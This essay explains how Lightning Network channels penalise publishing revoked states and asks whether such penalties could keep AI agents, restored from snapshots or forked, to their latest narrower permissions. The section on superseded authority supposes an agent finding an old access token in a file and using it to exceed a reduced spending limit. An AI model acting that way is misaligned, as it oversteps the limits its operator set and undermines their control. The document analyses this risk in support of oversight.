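# Breach penalties in payment channels as a model for keeping AI agents to their latest commitments

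## What are payment channels and restorable agents, and why do old states remain usable?

A payment channel lets two parties lock money on a blockchain and then privately change how it is divided between them, by exchanging signed transactions that they hold back from publishing. The best-known channels make up the Lightning Network, a payment system built on Bitcoin. A party to a Lightning channel who publishes an out-of-date division can lose all its money in the channel to the other party. This penalty addresses a problem that also arises with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out. An organisation may give an agent wide permissions and later cut them, but saved copies of the agent from before the cut can still run. Nobody appears to have proposed the whole Lightning penalty for AI agents, although each of its parts has been studied.

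### Bitcoin transactions, signatures and time locks

Bitcoin's blockchain is a public list of transactions, grouped into blocks, that a network of computers called nodes stores and checks. Each transaction creates one or more outputs. An output is an amount of bitcoin with a condition for spending it, usually a digital signature that only the holder of a certain secret key can produce. A later transaction spends the output by identifying it and supplying the signature. It must spend the whole amount, so a payer who owes less sends herself the rest in another output. Bitcoin has no accounts, so owning bitcoin means being able to sign for an output that no recorded transaction has spent.

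An owner can sign two transactions that spend the same output, one paying a shopkeeper and one paying herself, and both signatures will be genuine. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that proposed the currency, treated this "double-spending" as the main obstacle to electronic cash without a bank. Its solution was to have the nodes agree on a single public order of transactions. Nodes reject any block that spends an output a second time, so the first of two conflicting transactions to enter the blockchain takes effect and the other becomes void.

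Only the order in which transactions are recorded counts. A signature has no date that nodes could check, so a transaction signed a year ago and kept on a hard disk is as valid as one signed this morning, provided the output it spends is still unspent.

Channels need two further kinds of spending condition. An output can require signatures from two parties, so that neither can move the money alone. This protects each party from the other, but it also allows blackmail, since either can freeze the whole sum by refusing to sign. A time lock addresses this problem. Lightning Labs' *Timelocks* defines a time-locked transaction as one that is valid only after a certain period has passed. An absolute lock specifies a date or block number, while a relative lock counts from when the output entered the blockchain. *OP_CHECKLOCKTIMEVERIFY*, a proposal now in force on Bitcoin, introduced an instruction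 that can also place the lock on the output itself.

All these locks set an earliest time for spending. Bitcoin has no lock that sets a latest time, so two parties cannot make a signed transaction expire at midnight. The closest they can get is to give someone a competing way to spend the same output from midnight on.

### Why two parties open a channel

Recording every payment on the blockchain is slow and costs a fee each time. Poon and Dryja set out the Lightning design in a 2015 draft, *The Bitcoin Lightning Network*. They put Bitcoin's capacity at around 7 transactions a second, compared with an estimated 45,000 for Visa at its holiday peak. They calculated that Bitcoin would need a block of nearly 8 gigabytes every ten minutes to match that peak. They proposed keeping most payments off the blockchain, because other nodes don't need to receive a payment that only two people care about.

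*Contracts*, a chapter of Bitcoin's developer guide, gives an example in which Alice moderates posts on Bob's forum and wants to be paid after each one, but Bob would have to pay a fee on each of hundreds of tiny payments. So Bob prepares a funding transaction, which moves 100 millibitcoins (thousandths of a bitcoin) into an output that needs both their signatures to spend. Before publishing it on the blockchain, he prepares a refund that returns the whole sum to him after 24 hours, and has Alice sign it. Without the refund, she could lock up his money by refusing to sign. Once the funding transaction is public, Bob pays Alice by signing new versions of the refund without the time lock. One version gives her 1 millibitcoin and him 99, and a later one might give her 2 and him 98. Alice keeps each version but publishes only the last, at the end of the day, so the blockchain records just two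 transactions however many posts she has moderated.

Each of these versions is a commitment transaction, a signed transaction kept ready to publish that splits the channel's funds in one agreed way. All of them spend the same output, so only one can take effect. Publishing one without the other party's cooperation is called a force close.

The ability to force close is essential to the design. *Bitcoin Payment Channels, A Taxonomy* lists as a defining property of a channel that either party can leave unilaterally, at any time, with its full balance, though perhaps after a wait. A party whose partner has vanished or turned hostile therefore needs a transaction that is already complete or that it can complete with its own signature. Old states remain usable because such a transaction needs no further consent from the partner, so it still works after the partner has stopped consenting to it.

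### Why an old balance stays valid

In the forum case, the old versions do little harm. Each gives Alice less than the latest one does, so she has no reason to publish them, and Bob can't publish them without her signature. The only old state Bob can publish is the original refund. If Alice's internet connection fails and she misses the 24-hour deadline, he can publish the refund and take back all 100 millibitcoins, including what she has earned.

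Old transactions become a problem when money can flow in both directions. Suppose Alice has earned 40 millibitcoins and then buys something from Bob for 15. The new commitment transaction gives her 25 and Bob 75, but she still has the version that gives her 40, which Bob signed. In *Bi-directional micropayment channels with CHECKLOCKTIMEVERIFY*, a message to Bitcoin's developers, Cook (2015) explained that the receiver can sign any transaction the payer ever sent, and so can pick the one that pays most. Bob cannot cancel the old transaction, which becomes void only if a rival transaction that spends the same output is recorded first.

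Any old state that divides the channel's funds differently from the current one is better for exactly one party, at the other's expense. Let C be the sum locked in the channel, and let A(k) and B(k) be Alice's and Bob's balances in state k. Leaving fees aside, A(k) + B(k) = C for every k. If n is the current state and state k is recorded instead, Alice gains A(k) − A(n) and Bob gains B(k) − B(n), which is the same amount with the opposite sign. Suppose the channel above moves to a third state, in which Alice has 30 and Bob has 70. Alice would now do best with the state that gave her 40, and Bob would prefer the one that gave him 75.

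Both parties in a Lightning channel can act on such preferences because each holds its own version of every commitment transaction, already signed by the other. Poon and Dryja write of a new commitment transaction "superseding the old one" by novation, the legal term for replacing one contract with another. That describes the agreement between Alice and Bob well, but nothing has been replaced on the blockchain, where neither transaction has yet appeared and either would pass every check.

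An obvious remedy is to number the versions and let the highest number win. Bitcoin's original software did this, according to *OTS-PC* (2025), by allowing a new version of an unrecorded transaction to replace an older one if its sequence numbers were higher. Bitcoin Wiki's *Payment channels* reproduces an email in which Nakamoto, who wrote that software, explained how a group could keep updating a transaction this way and have only the final outcome recorded. The page also notes a flaw in the scheme, which is that a party could collude with a miner (an operator who assembles new blocks) to record a version that was not the final one. Miners were supposed to prefer the version with the higher sequence number, but a block containing the lower-numbered version was still valid.

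Poon and Dryja's design instead leaves the old transaction valid but penalises publishing it. Each party gives the other a secret that can be used to seize the first party's money if that party publishes the old version. According to *OTS-PC*, this design is now standardised and powers the Lightning Network.

### AI agents, snapshots and forks

An AI agent works in a loop. The language model picks an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model before it picks the next action. The tools may edit files, run commands, send mail or make payments. To use an outside service, the agent needs credentials, such as passwords, keys or access tokens, which the service checks before accepting a request. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and can copy, stop or restore it.

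An agent's own record of instructions and approvals thus shapes what it attempts, while the credentials that services accept separately determine which attempts succeed.

Agents increasingly run for long periods, and they fail along the way. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a security study of how agents recover from failures, cites a survey of enterprises in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported lost revenue from agent failures. Restarting an agent from nothing several hours into a task wastes the conversation, files and half-finished steps it has built up. Developers therefore save snapshots, also called checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's conversation, memory, files or running processes. Restoring an agent means resuming it from a snapshot, without anything it has learned since. Forking it means starting another running copy from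 the same state, so a developer can try two approaches to a problem and keep the better result.

Wu and colleagues examined twelve systems that do this and chose five as representative. They differ a good deal in what they save.

| System | What a snapshot holds | When the system takes one | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Conversation, intermediate results, pending steps | At each step of the workflow | Resume from the latest snapshot, or branch off from an earlier one |
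| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs, the agents' memory | By default, when a task finishes | Resume from a chosen snapshot without repeating finished tasks |
| Hermes | Project files | Before file changes and recognised destructive commands | Bring back the files and undo the latest turn of the conversation |
| Cline | Project files, matched to a point in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands | Bring back the files, the task history or both |
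| E2B | Files and memory of an isolated machine, including running programs | When the developer asks for one | Start one or several new machines from it |

Hermes keeps at most 20 snapshots per project by default, but LangGraph, Cline and E2B set no default limit. A snapshot taken before an agent's permissions changed may therefore stay in storage for months after the change. If the agent's memory or files contained an access token when an E2B snapshot was taken, the snapshot contains the token too, and so does every machine the operator starts from it.

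A snapshot does not capture the world outside the agent, even if it covers an entire machine. Wu and colleagues use the term recovery boundary for the line between what a restore puts back and what it leaves as it is. In their model, a restored agent continues with the old internal state for everything inside the boundary and the present state of mailboxes, payment systems, databases and staff lists. The saved state matched the outside world when the system took the snapshot, but it may no longer match when the agent resumes.

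One of their examples is an agent that has a list of current employees who may receive confidential documents. After an employee leaves, the operator restores the agent from an earlier snapshot, which brings back the old list. The agent then sends confidential documents to someone who no longer works there. In another example, an agent asks a cloud service for a new key, intending to cancel its old one, but crashes before it can record the new key. After the restore, it asks again and receives a second new key. The first new key remains active, and the agent has no record of it.

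### Superseded authority

Alice's commitment transaction for 40 millibitcoins and the agent's outdated list of recipients are both examples of superseded authority, which is a once-valid permission or commitment that a later, usually narrower one has replaced. Superseded authority causes trouble when the holder still has it, would benefit more from using it than its replacement, and can present it to someone who will honour it.

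Bitcoin always meets the last of these conditions, because nodes' rules don't distinguish an old commitment transaction from a current one. Whether an AI agent meets it depends on the service that receives the agent's requests. Suppose an employer cuts a purchasing agent's spending limit from $10,000 to $500, and the agent is later restored from a snapshot taken before the cut. If the payment service looks up the current limit at each request, the agent has the wrong limit in memory but can't spend more than $500. If the service accepts any token that it issued and never cancelled, the old token in the snapshot still lets the agent spend up to $10,000.

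Motives also vary more than in a channel, where the party who publishes an old state stands to gain money. An operator might deliberately restore the purchasing agent to complete an order that the new limit forbids. The agent might find the old token in a file and use it because that makes its task easier. A routine restore after a crash might also bring the old limit back accidentally. Similar accidents can happen in Lightning, and Bitcoin Optech's *LN-Penalty* warns that a user whose software resets to an earlier state can lose everything in the channel.

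Parties to a Lightning channel accept that old states remain usable and rely on a financial penalty to deter each other from using them. Could the risk of losing money locked in advance also keep an AI agent to its latest commitments, when its operator can restore it to a time before it made them or run many copies of it at once?

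## How does revocation make an old balance costly to publish?

In Lightning, a party revokes an old commitment transaction by giving the other party the secret that makes the transaction costly to publish. The transaction stays valid, so the textbook *Mastering the Lightning Network* calls "revoke" a misnomer.

Suppose Alice and Bob have a channel of 10 units. In state 1, Alice has 9 and Bob has 1. Alice then buys something from Bob for 8, so in state 2 she has 1 and he has 9. Alice would gain 8 if state 1 were published on the blockchain instead of state 2, so Bob wants protection against that before he hands over the goods. This example leaves out fees and treats the purchase as a single change of balance. In practice, Lightning adds a payment to the channel as pending and then settles it, which takes two rounds of the procedure below.

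### Two versions of each state

Alice and Bob each hold a version of every commitment transaction that lacks only their own signature. Both versions of a state divide the money the same way, but whoever publishes one has to wait to spend their share, while the other party can spend theirs immediately.

| | Alice's version, which only she can publish | Bob's version, which only he can publish |
|---|---|---|
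| State 1 | 9 to Alice after a delay, 1 to Bob at once | 9 to Alice at once, 1 to Bob after a delay |
| State 2 | 1 to Alice after a delay, 9 to Bob at once | 1 to Alice at once, 9 to Bob after a delay |

Poon and Dryja use the difference between the versions to "ascribe blame". If both parties held the same transaction, no one could tell from the blockchain which of them had published an old state, and a penalty could fall on the victim. Bob can't frame Alice by publishing her version himself, because it still lacks her signature. Bitcoin Optech (2020) described a proposal by the developer Lloyd Fournier for a single shared transaction, in which a special kind of signature would identify the publisher instead.

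The penalty works through the delayed share. *BOLT #3*, the part of Lightning's official specification that covers transaction formats, defines two ways to spend the output that pays Alice in her own version. Alice can spend it with her own key once the delay has passed, or anyone who can sign with a separate revocation key can spend it immediately. Nobody can sign with that revocation key while the state is current, but revoking the state enables Bob to do so.

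The delay is a relative time lock, so it puts no limit on how long the channel can stay open. Each party specifies how long the other must wait. Poon and Dryja used 40 days in their examples. *Mastering the Lightning Network* uses 432 blocks, about three days at Bitcoin's usual pace, and explains that channels with more money usually have longer delays. Weintraub, Nita-Rotaru and colleagues (2024) explain in *Payout Races and Congested Channels* that without a delay, the two parties would race to spend the same output. A longer delay gives Bob more time to notice a breach, but it also makes Alice wait longer for her own money if Bob disappears and she honestly closes the channel.

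### Why the parties sign before they revoke

Moving from state 1 to state 2 takes four messages. A "commitment_signed" message carries a signature for the recipient's new version, and a "revoke_and_ack" message carries the secret that revokes the sender's old version. The table shows which states each party could publish after each message without risking a penalty.

| Message | Alice can safely publish | Bob can safely publish |
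|---|---|---|
| Before the update | State 1 | State 1 |
| 1. Alice signs Bob's version of state 2 | State 1 | State 1 or 2 |
| 2. Bob reveals the secret for his version of state 1 | State 1 | State 2 |
| 3. Bob signs Alice's version of state 2 | State 1 or 2 | State 2 |
| 4. Alice reveals the secret for her version of state 1 | State 2 | State 2 |

Both parties can safely close the channel at every point. If messages 3 and 4 were reversed, Alice would reveal the secret for state 1 before she had Bob's signature for state 2. Bob could then take her 9 units if she published state 1, and she would have no other state to publish. He could refuse to sign and demand a share of her money in return for closing the channel. Reversing messages 1 and 2 would put Bob in the same position.

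The drawback of signing first is that each party in turn briefly holds two usable states. After message 3, Alice could still publish the state that gives her 9, which she would prefer. *A Technical Walkthrough of Hash Time Locked Contracts and Lightning Channel Operations* (Mouton, 2023) explains that a payer revokes the better state anyway because the seller won't release the goods until the payment is final. Bob should therefore not count himself as paid until message 4 arrives. If it never does, he can force close with his version of state 2, although Alice may get state 1 recorded first.

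In Poon and Dryja's draft, both parties signed the new versions before either revoked an old one. Mouton points out that in the present protocol, the two parties' versions can advance separately and stay out of step indefinitely. This makes the exchange harder to check by hand. Weintraub and colleagues modeled it formally and had a program search every possible sequence of messages. They found one after which either party could claim a pending payment, possibly against the other's expectations, and reproduced it with real Lightning software. The flaw affects payments still in progress, so it doesn't reopen balances that both parties have finished revoking.

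### How two secrets make one key

Bob must not be able to sign with the revocation key while the state is current, or he could seize Alice's money after an honest force close. Alice must never be able to sign with it, or she could collect her money without waiting. BOLT #3 meets both requirements by building the key from one secret of Bob's and one of Alice's.

A Bitcoin private key is a large number. The matching public key is a point on a mathematical curve, which the owner calculates by multiplying a fixed, publicly known point G by the private key. This multiplication is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it with today's computers.

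When the channel opens, Bob chooses a base secret b and gives Alice the point B = b·G. For each new state, Alice has a per-commitment secret s, and she gives Bob the point S = s·G. Both of them can then calculate the public revocation key R for Alice's version of that state:

R = H(B‖S)·B + H(S‖B)·S

H is SHA-256, a hash function, which turns any data into a 256-bit number that nobody can work backwards from. B‖S means the two points written one after the other. The private key r that matches R has the same form, with the secrets in place of the points:

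r = H(B‖S)·b + H(S‖B)·s

Multiplying r by G gives R, so a signature made with r satisfies the revocation condition. Before the revocation, Alice knows s and Bob knows b, and neither can calculate r. Once Alice reveals s, Bob knows both numbers and can calculate r. He can check s by multiplying it by G and comparing the result with S. Alice still doesn't know b, so she can't calculate r. For Bob's versions, the roles are reversed, with Alice holding the base secret and Bob holding the per-commitment secrets.

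The hashes prevent Bob from choosing a point that would let him sign before Alice revokes anything. If the public key were simply B + S and Bob saw Alice's first point S before choosing his own, he could pick a number y and announce B = y·G − S. The sum would then be y·G, and he could sign with y immediately. With the hashes in the formula, changing B also changes the numbers that multiply both points, so he can't choose a B that cancels S.

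### Storing millions of secrets

A busy channel may pass through millions of states, and Bob must be able to respond to any that Alice has revoked. If he had to store each secret separately, his records would grow with every payment. BOLT #3 avoids this by having Alice derive all her secrets from a single random seed.

The seed yields up to 2^48 − 1 numbered secrets, about 281 trillion, which Alice uses in descending order. To compute a secret, she starts with the seed and reads the 48 binary digits of the secret's number from left to right. At each 1, she flips the corresponding bit of the current value and hashes the result, and at each 0 she leaves the value unchanged. A secret whose number ends in zeros is therefore an intermediate value in computing every secret whose number differs only in those final digits.

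Bob can use the secret whose number ends in 1000 to calculate the seven whose numbers end in 1001 to 1111, by applying the remaining steps. Alice works downwards, so he has already received those seven and can delete them, keeping only the new one. He can't calculate the next secret, whose number ends in 0111, because that would mean reversing a hash. He must not have that secret yet, because it belongs to a state that Alice has not revoked.

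Bob never needs to store more than 49 secrets and their numbers, which take up less than 2 kilobytes. Each time a secret arrives, he checks that it reproduces the stored secrets it should, and reports an error if it doesn't. Poon and Dryja's draft had a similar arrangement, in which Alice generated her keys in a long chain and periodically disclosed a master key from which Bob could recover all the older ones.

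### What happens when Alice publishes the old state

Suppose Alice publishes her version of state 1 after Bob has delivered the goods. The nodes accept it. Once it enters a block, Bob can spend his 1 unit immediately, but Alice must wait 432 blocks to spend her 9 units.

Bob's node has to notice when an old balance is published. *BOLT #5*, the part of the specification on handling on-chain transactions, requires a node with money at stake to monitor the blockchain for transactions that spend the channel's outputs. Every way of closing the channel spends the funding output, so Bob's node can watch that output.

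Bob's node must also work out which state Alice has published. Each commitment transaction contains a 48-bit state number, split between two fields. The parties disguise the number by combining it with a value derived from keys they both know, so that outsiders can't see how many times the channel has changed. Bob's node removes the disguise, finds that the transaction belongs to state 1, and retrieves the secret that Alice revealed for that state.

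Bob now calculates the revocation key and signs a penalty transaction that sends Alice's 9 units to himself. The delay doesn't apply to him. With his own 1 unit, he has all 10. Of the 9 he seized, 8 already belonged to him under state 2, so Alice has lost the 1 unit she could have kept by behaving honestly. If he had not responded, she would have ended up with 9, so whether the threat deters her depends on how likely he is to respond.

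Bob can still use the revocation key after the 432-block delay, but by then Alice can spend the output too, and whoever's transaction enters the blockchain first gets the money. Alice can have hers ready in advance, so Bob should treat the end of the delay as a deadline. Under BOLT #5, his node keeps watching even after his penalty transaction enters a block, until that block is at least 100 deep (about 17 hours), because nodes occasionally replace the most recent blocks with others.

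Bob's response is more complicated if state 1 included pending payments, which have their own outputs. *Lightning transactions with v3 and ephemeral anchors* (Teinturier, 2024) explains that a revocation key lets the other party spend every output of the old transaction. Alice may move some of the pending payments into follow-up transactions before Bob acts. She must also wait out a delay before spending from those transactions, while Bob can use the revocation key to claim the money immediately.

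Bob can collect everything in one penalty transaction, but if Alice moves a pending payment first, that transaction becomes invalid and he has to prepare another. A drafting note in BOLT #5 says she might delay him this way long enough to escape the penalty, and suggests splitting the penalty transaction into parts.

### What watchtowers hold

All this assumes that Bob's node is running. *Watchtowers*, part of the documentation for the widely used Lightning program Core Lightning, explains that the protocol is designed for nodes that are always online, and that a node that goes offline may lose money if the other party publishes an outdated state. *OTS-PC* lists this need for active monitoring as a limitation of current channels. Poon and Dryja already suggested that a user could have a third party, now called a watchtower, watch the blockchain in return for a fee built into the transaction.

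A watchtower needs enough information to punish a breach, but Bob may not want it to know his balances, and he doesn't want it to be able to take his money. The documentation of Decred, a cryptocurrency with its own Lightning software, describes a solution. After each update, Bob's node sends the watchtower a package about the state that Alice has just revoked. The package contains part of the hash that identifies her old commitment transaction, along with the keys and signatures for a penalty transaction. Bob's node encrypts the keys and signatures, using the full hash as the encryption key.

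The watchtower compares each new transaction on the blockchain with the partial hashes it has stored. If Alice never cheats, it never finds a match and can't read the package. If she publishes the old state, the watchtower uses the full hash of her transaction to decrypt the package, then completes the penalty transaction and publishes it. Bob's signature covers where the money goes, so the watchtower can't redirect it to itself.

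The encryption works only if the watchtower cannot guess the hash in advance. *Peer Protocol*, another part of the specification, therefore has the parties use different keys for each commitment transaction, so that even someone who has seen one transaction cannot predict the hash of another.

Developers have considered other ways to divide the work between the user and the watchtower. BOLT #3 describes giving the watchtower the revealed secrets in their compact form, along with the public points it needs to rebuild the spending conditions, so that it has to store only signatures for each state. In the simpler mechanism documented in Core Lightning's *commitment_revocation*, the program produces a finished penalty transaction whenever the other party revokes a state, and the user can pass that transaction to a watchtower. This leaves the user's software with less to do, but a watchtower that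 receives the transaction unencrypted learns more about the channel.

Bob's node can back up a state only after Alice has revealed its secret, and Alice may try to interfere before then. In *Trustless Watchtowers*, a 2018 exchange on the Lightning developers' mailing list, a participant describes how she could do this if she learned which watchtower Bob used. She could send it random data under the partial hash of her own commitment transaction before Bob sent the real package. A watchtower that stored only one package per partial hash would keep Alice's useless package. The proposed remedy is to store every package as a separate record.

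Some watchtowers are free. Bitcoin Optech's *Watchtowers* explains that a penalty transaction can also pay the watchtower a share of the money it recovers, so the service is paid only if Bob needs its help.

### The features on which the penalty rests

Poon and Dryja note that both parties have a reason to delete their old commitment transactions, because they are dangerous to keep. But Bob can't confirm that Alice has deleted hers, since she could have copied the files anywhere. The design therefore assumes that a cheater keeps every old state usable and will publish whichever one pays best. The penalty still works because Bob has a matching secret for every state Alice has revoked.

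Bob holds the proof, and Alice can't take a secret back once she has sent it. If she restores her computer from a backup made during state 1, her node may have no record of state 2, but Bob's records don't change. He also has the strongest reason to use them, since she would be robbing him and the penalty goes to him.

Letting the victim seize everything works only in a channel with exactly two parties. Bitcoin Optech gives the example of a third party, Carol, joining Alice and Bob's channel. If Alice published a state that gave her money belonging to both Bob and Carol, each of them would need to be able to recover their own part without the other's help, but neither should be able to take the other's part.

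The money at risk is already locked in the funding output on the blockchain. Alice can't withdraw it before she cheats, because she needs either Bob's agreement or a commitment transaction, and publishing an old commitment transaction lets him claim her share. He doesn't have to know her real name, take her to court or find her other assets, but he can't recover more than the channel contains, however much harm she has done him elsewhere.

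Only one commitment transaction can ever take effect, because all of them spend the same funding output. Alice may have saved a thousand old states, but she can use only one. Publishing it closes the channel, and Bob can then claim all the money that her breach released. A single deposit is therefore enough to cover all the old states.

Bitcoin's nodes enforce the penalty only by verifying signatures and counting blocks. Bob's signature with the revocation key is enough to show that Alice had revoked the state she published, because he could not have made it without her secret. Her reason for publishing it doesn't affect the outcome, so an honest user whose node lost its recent records is penalized in the same way as a thief.

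## When does the penalty make cheating unprofitable?

Whether the penalty deters Alice depends on how likely she thinks Bob is to enforce it in time, and on how much she still has in the channel.

### The break-even probability

Let a be Alice's balance in the current state and b her balance in an old state, with b larger than a. Let p be the probability that Bob claims the penalty in time. If Alice closes the channel honestly, she receives a. If she publishes the old state, she receives b when Bob fails to respond and nothing when he succeeds, which averages out at (1 − p)b. Leaving fees aside, she gains nothing on average by cheating if

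(1 − p)b ≤ a, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − a/b.

The table works this out for three cases in a channel of 10 units.

| Alice's current balance (a) | Her old balance (b) | Her gain if Bob misses the breach | Her loss if he responds | Lowest p that deters her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 0.1 | 0.99 |

If Alice is caught cheating, she loses only the remaining balance she would have kept by closing honestly, so the penalty deters her less as that balance shrinks. With 4 units left and 1 to gain, she would lose on average even if Bob missed three out of four breaches. With 0.1 left and 9.8 to gain, she would profit on average even if he missed only one in fifty. If she has nothing left, any chance of escaping the penalty makes cheating worthwhile.

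Alice can also choose which old state to publish. If Bob is equally likely to respond to any of them, she does best with the one that gave her the most. The required p therefore depends on her current balance as a fraction of the highest she has ever held in the channel, however long ago that was. Every payment Bob accepts from her lowers that fraction, so he must respond more reliably to keep cheating unprofitable.

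Alice acts on her own estimate of p, and she can choose when to cheat. Her node exchanges messages with Bob's, so she notices when his stops answering. She may not know whether he has hired a watchtower, and that uncertainty can deter her even if he hasn't.

### The channel reserve

Lightning requires each party to keep a minimum balance, called the channel reserve, on its own side of the channel. *BOLT #2*, the part of the specification that covers messages between the parties, suggests a reserve of 1% of the channel's total, so that each side "always has something to lose". Each party sets the other's reserve. For a newer way of opening channels, in which both parties can contribute money, *02 peer protocol* fixes the reserve at 1% of the combined sum or the smallest output the parties are willing to create, whichever is larger. In the Core Lightning documentation, *hook openchannel* advises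 users to accept less than 1% only from a party they trust.

The last row of the table shows the worst case under a 1% reserve once both parties have met it. Alice can't spend her last 0.1 units, and she can never have held more than 9.9 because Bob must also keep 0.1. The reserve therefore lowers the required p from 100% to about 99%, which is still very demanding.

A larger reserve would help more, but it would lock up much of the channel's money. If each party must keep a fraction r of the channel, Alice's balance can fall from 1 − r to r, and the required p is 1 − r/(1 − r). A reserve of 10% lowers the required p to 0.89. For a 50% chance of punishment to be enough, each party would have to reserve a third of the channel, leaving only a third of the money free to move.

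A new channel may not meet the reserve at first, because often only one party has put money in. This does little harm, since a party who has never held anything in the channel has no old state to publish that would pay them more. BOLT #2 also explains that the protocol always moves balances towards the reserve and maintains it once it is met.

Even a 1% reserve is a burden for companies that provide mobile wallets, since they need at least one channel with each customer. Teinturier (2023), in *Removing channel reserve for mobile wallet users*, pointed out that such a company must keep money idle in every channel, even where all the spendable funds belong to the customer. Customers also struggle to understand why they can't receive as much as their wallet seems to have room for. Teinturier proposed dropping the reserve on both sides of these channels.

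Teinturier accepted that a party with nothing at stake gains by publishing a revoked state, because it wins money if it succeeds and loses nothing if it fails. But he argued that a wallet company would still pay the blockchain fee for the commitment transaction, give up future fees from the customer, and risk its reputation, since the customer can prove publicly that the company published a revoked state. None of this protects the company from its customers, but Teinturier considered that risk acceptable because the possible damage is limited and a customer must already have paid the company fees to reach such a state. His argument depends on a continuing commercial relationship, and he still wanted the reserve for channels between ordinary nodes that forward payments.

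The reserve also has to outweigh anything else a cheater can take. If Alice can keep an extra amount g whether or not Bob responds, the condition becomes (1 − p)b + g ≤ a, and once g exceeds a, she gains by cheating even if punishment is certain. A change to LND, another Lightning program, followed similar reasoning. Bitcoin Optech's *Newsletter #126* describes a flaw that could have let one party steal some of the fees set aside for pending payments. The developer Johan Halseth proposed that LND accept a new payment only if the total the other party could steal this way stayed below the channel reserve. This would limit small channels, which have small reserves, to forwarding only a few payments at once.

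### When punishing costs more than it recovers

Bob may do better to ignore a breach if there is little to seize, because his penalty transaction costs a fee. Rain, Avarikioti and colleagues (2021) examined this problem in *Towards a Game-Theoretic Security Analysis of Off-Chain Protocols* by modelling the closing of a Lightning channel as a game. An earlier model covered only honest closing. In the 2021 game, a party can publish the current state or an old one, or propose a fair or unfair split for both to sign. The other party can sign, ignore the move or punish it. Each party's payoff is the money it receives minus the money it deserves under the latest state, with small adjustments for waiting and for freeing its funds.

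Rain and colleagues call a way of closing a channel secure if an honest party can't lose money whatever the other does, and if neither party can gain by departing from it. They assume that a penalty transaction always succeeds, so p is 1, and costs a fee f. They prove that honest closing is secure if each party's current balance is at least f. If Alice's balance is below f, the proof fails, because she can make Bob lose money by publishing an old state.

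The example is a channel of 10 units in which the penalty transaction costs 2. Alice and Bob start with 5 each, then Alice's balance falls to 3, 1.8 and finally 1. Each row of the table shows what happens if she publishes the state just before the current one.

| Alice's current balance | Old balance she publishes | Bob is owed | Bob gets if he punishes | Bob gets if he ignores it | Result for Alice |
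|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 5 | Bob punishes, she loses 3 |
| 1.8 | 3 | 8.2 | 8 | 7 | Bob punishes, she loses 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 9 | 8 | 8.2 | Bob ignores it, she gains 0.8 |

In the second row, Bob punishes Alice but still ends up 0.2 short of what she owed him, because the fee exceeds what she forfeits. In the last row, he would pay 2 to seize 1.8, so if he cares only about money, he lets her keep it. Alice does better here with the recent state than with the one that gave her 5, because Bob would have punished that one. Rain and colleagues therefore advise never letting the other party's balance fall below the cost of a penalty transaction.

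A 1% reserve may not meet that standard in a small channel when fees are high, because it may not cover the cost of the penalty transaction. Kumar (2026), in *What Does It Cost to Force-Close a Lightning Channel?*, traced 973,581 channel closes on the blockchain between January 2018 and October 2026. In 2021, 41% of the force closes of publicly announced channels cost more than 1% of the channel's capacity in fees. By 2026, after fees had fallen, the figure was 8%. These costs usually cover several transactions, so a penalty transaction alone would often cost less.

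Alice can steal only small sums through this gap, however. Bob ignores the breach only if her old balance is less than f, so she gains less than f. The model also leaves out the fee she must pay to collect her delayed output, which could take most of that gain. A more serious possibility is that she accepts a loss and publishes a state like the one in the second row just to cost Bob money.

Rain and colleagues also considered a version in which the parties can agree on further payments while they are closing the channel. In that version, a rational party's best move is no longer to publish the latest state without the other's signature. An honest close that both parties sign is still a best move, except in one special case. Weintraub and colleagues object that the model follows Poon and Dryja's original design and omits significant later changes to the protocol. Its results are therefore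 better evidence about the general logic of the penalty than about how current software behaves.

### What can delay or block the penalty

In practice p is less than 1, because Bob must notice the breach, send his transaction and have a miner record it before Alice's delay runs out. BOLT #2 recommends a delay long enough for this but gives no number. Kumar found that 49% of the delays revealed by force closes were 144 blocks, or about a day, and 10% were around two weeks.

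The simplest threat is that neither Bob's node nor a watchtower is running. Kumar documents a similar failure with pending payments. A node that forwards a payment pays out on one channel and collects on another, using a secret that the next party reveals when it takes the money. If the node doesn't use the secret before a deadline, it can't recover what it paid out. Kumar found 38 such losses since 2021, totaling 0.44 bitcoin. In every case the secret had appeared on the blockchain, typically 58 blocks before the node's chance to collect ended. The losses did not cluster in 2023, when fees were high, so Kumar attributes them to nodes that were offline or failed to act. A node that misses such a deadline could miss a breach in the same way.

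A node that responds can still fail if the blockchain is congested. Blocks have limited space, and miners prefer transactions that pay more, so a transaction with too low a fee may wait for days. Kumar measured how long after expiry nodes reclaimed pending payments. Half of these transactions entered a block within about 3 blocks of the expiry. The share that took more than 40 blocks was at most 8% in each year from 2019 to 2022, but reached 18.2% in 2023. When fees were high, older channels did worse than newer ones (30.5% against 20.6%) because their transaction fees were fixed at signing, while newer channels let the node raise them.

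Those percentages overstate the danger to a penalty. Bob can sign his penalty transaction alone and choose its fee when he sends it. With a one-day delay, a 40-block wait would still leave him about 100 blocks. An attacker might try to cause congestion by closing many channels at once. The largest burst Kumar found was 8,990 force closes within about two hours, in September 2024. But Lightning's closes and the transactions they require have never accounted for more than 0.18% of Bitcoin's fees in any year. High fees didn't set off waves of closes either. In the two weeks from the start of a fee spike, force closes ran at 0.97 times their earlier level.

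An attacker can also keep new blocks from a node so that it learns of events too late, as described in *Time-Dilation Attacks on the Lightning Network* (2020). In a replacement-cycling attack, the attacker repeatedly displaces a victim's unconfirmed transaction with a competing one until the deadline for a pending payment passes. Kumar searched the blockchain for the pattern that a successful replacement-cycling attack would leave, and found it only where one operator had tested the attack against its own node.

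Miners can also stop a penalty, since they decide which transactions go into a block. *Bribe & Fork* (2024) describes how Alice could exploit this. She publishes the old state and attaches a large miner fee to the transaction that will collect her money after the delay. Miners can earn that fee only if they leave out Bob's penalty transaction until the delay ends.

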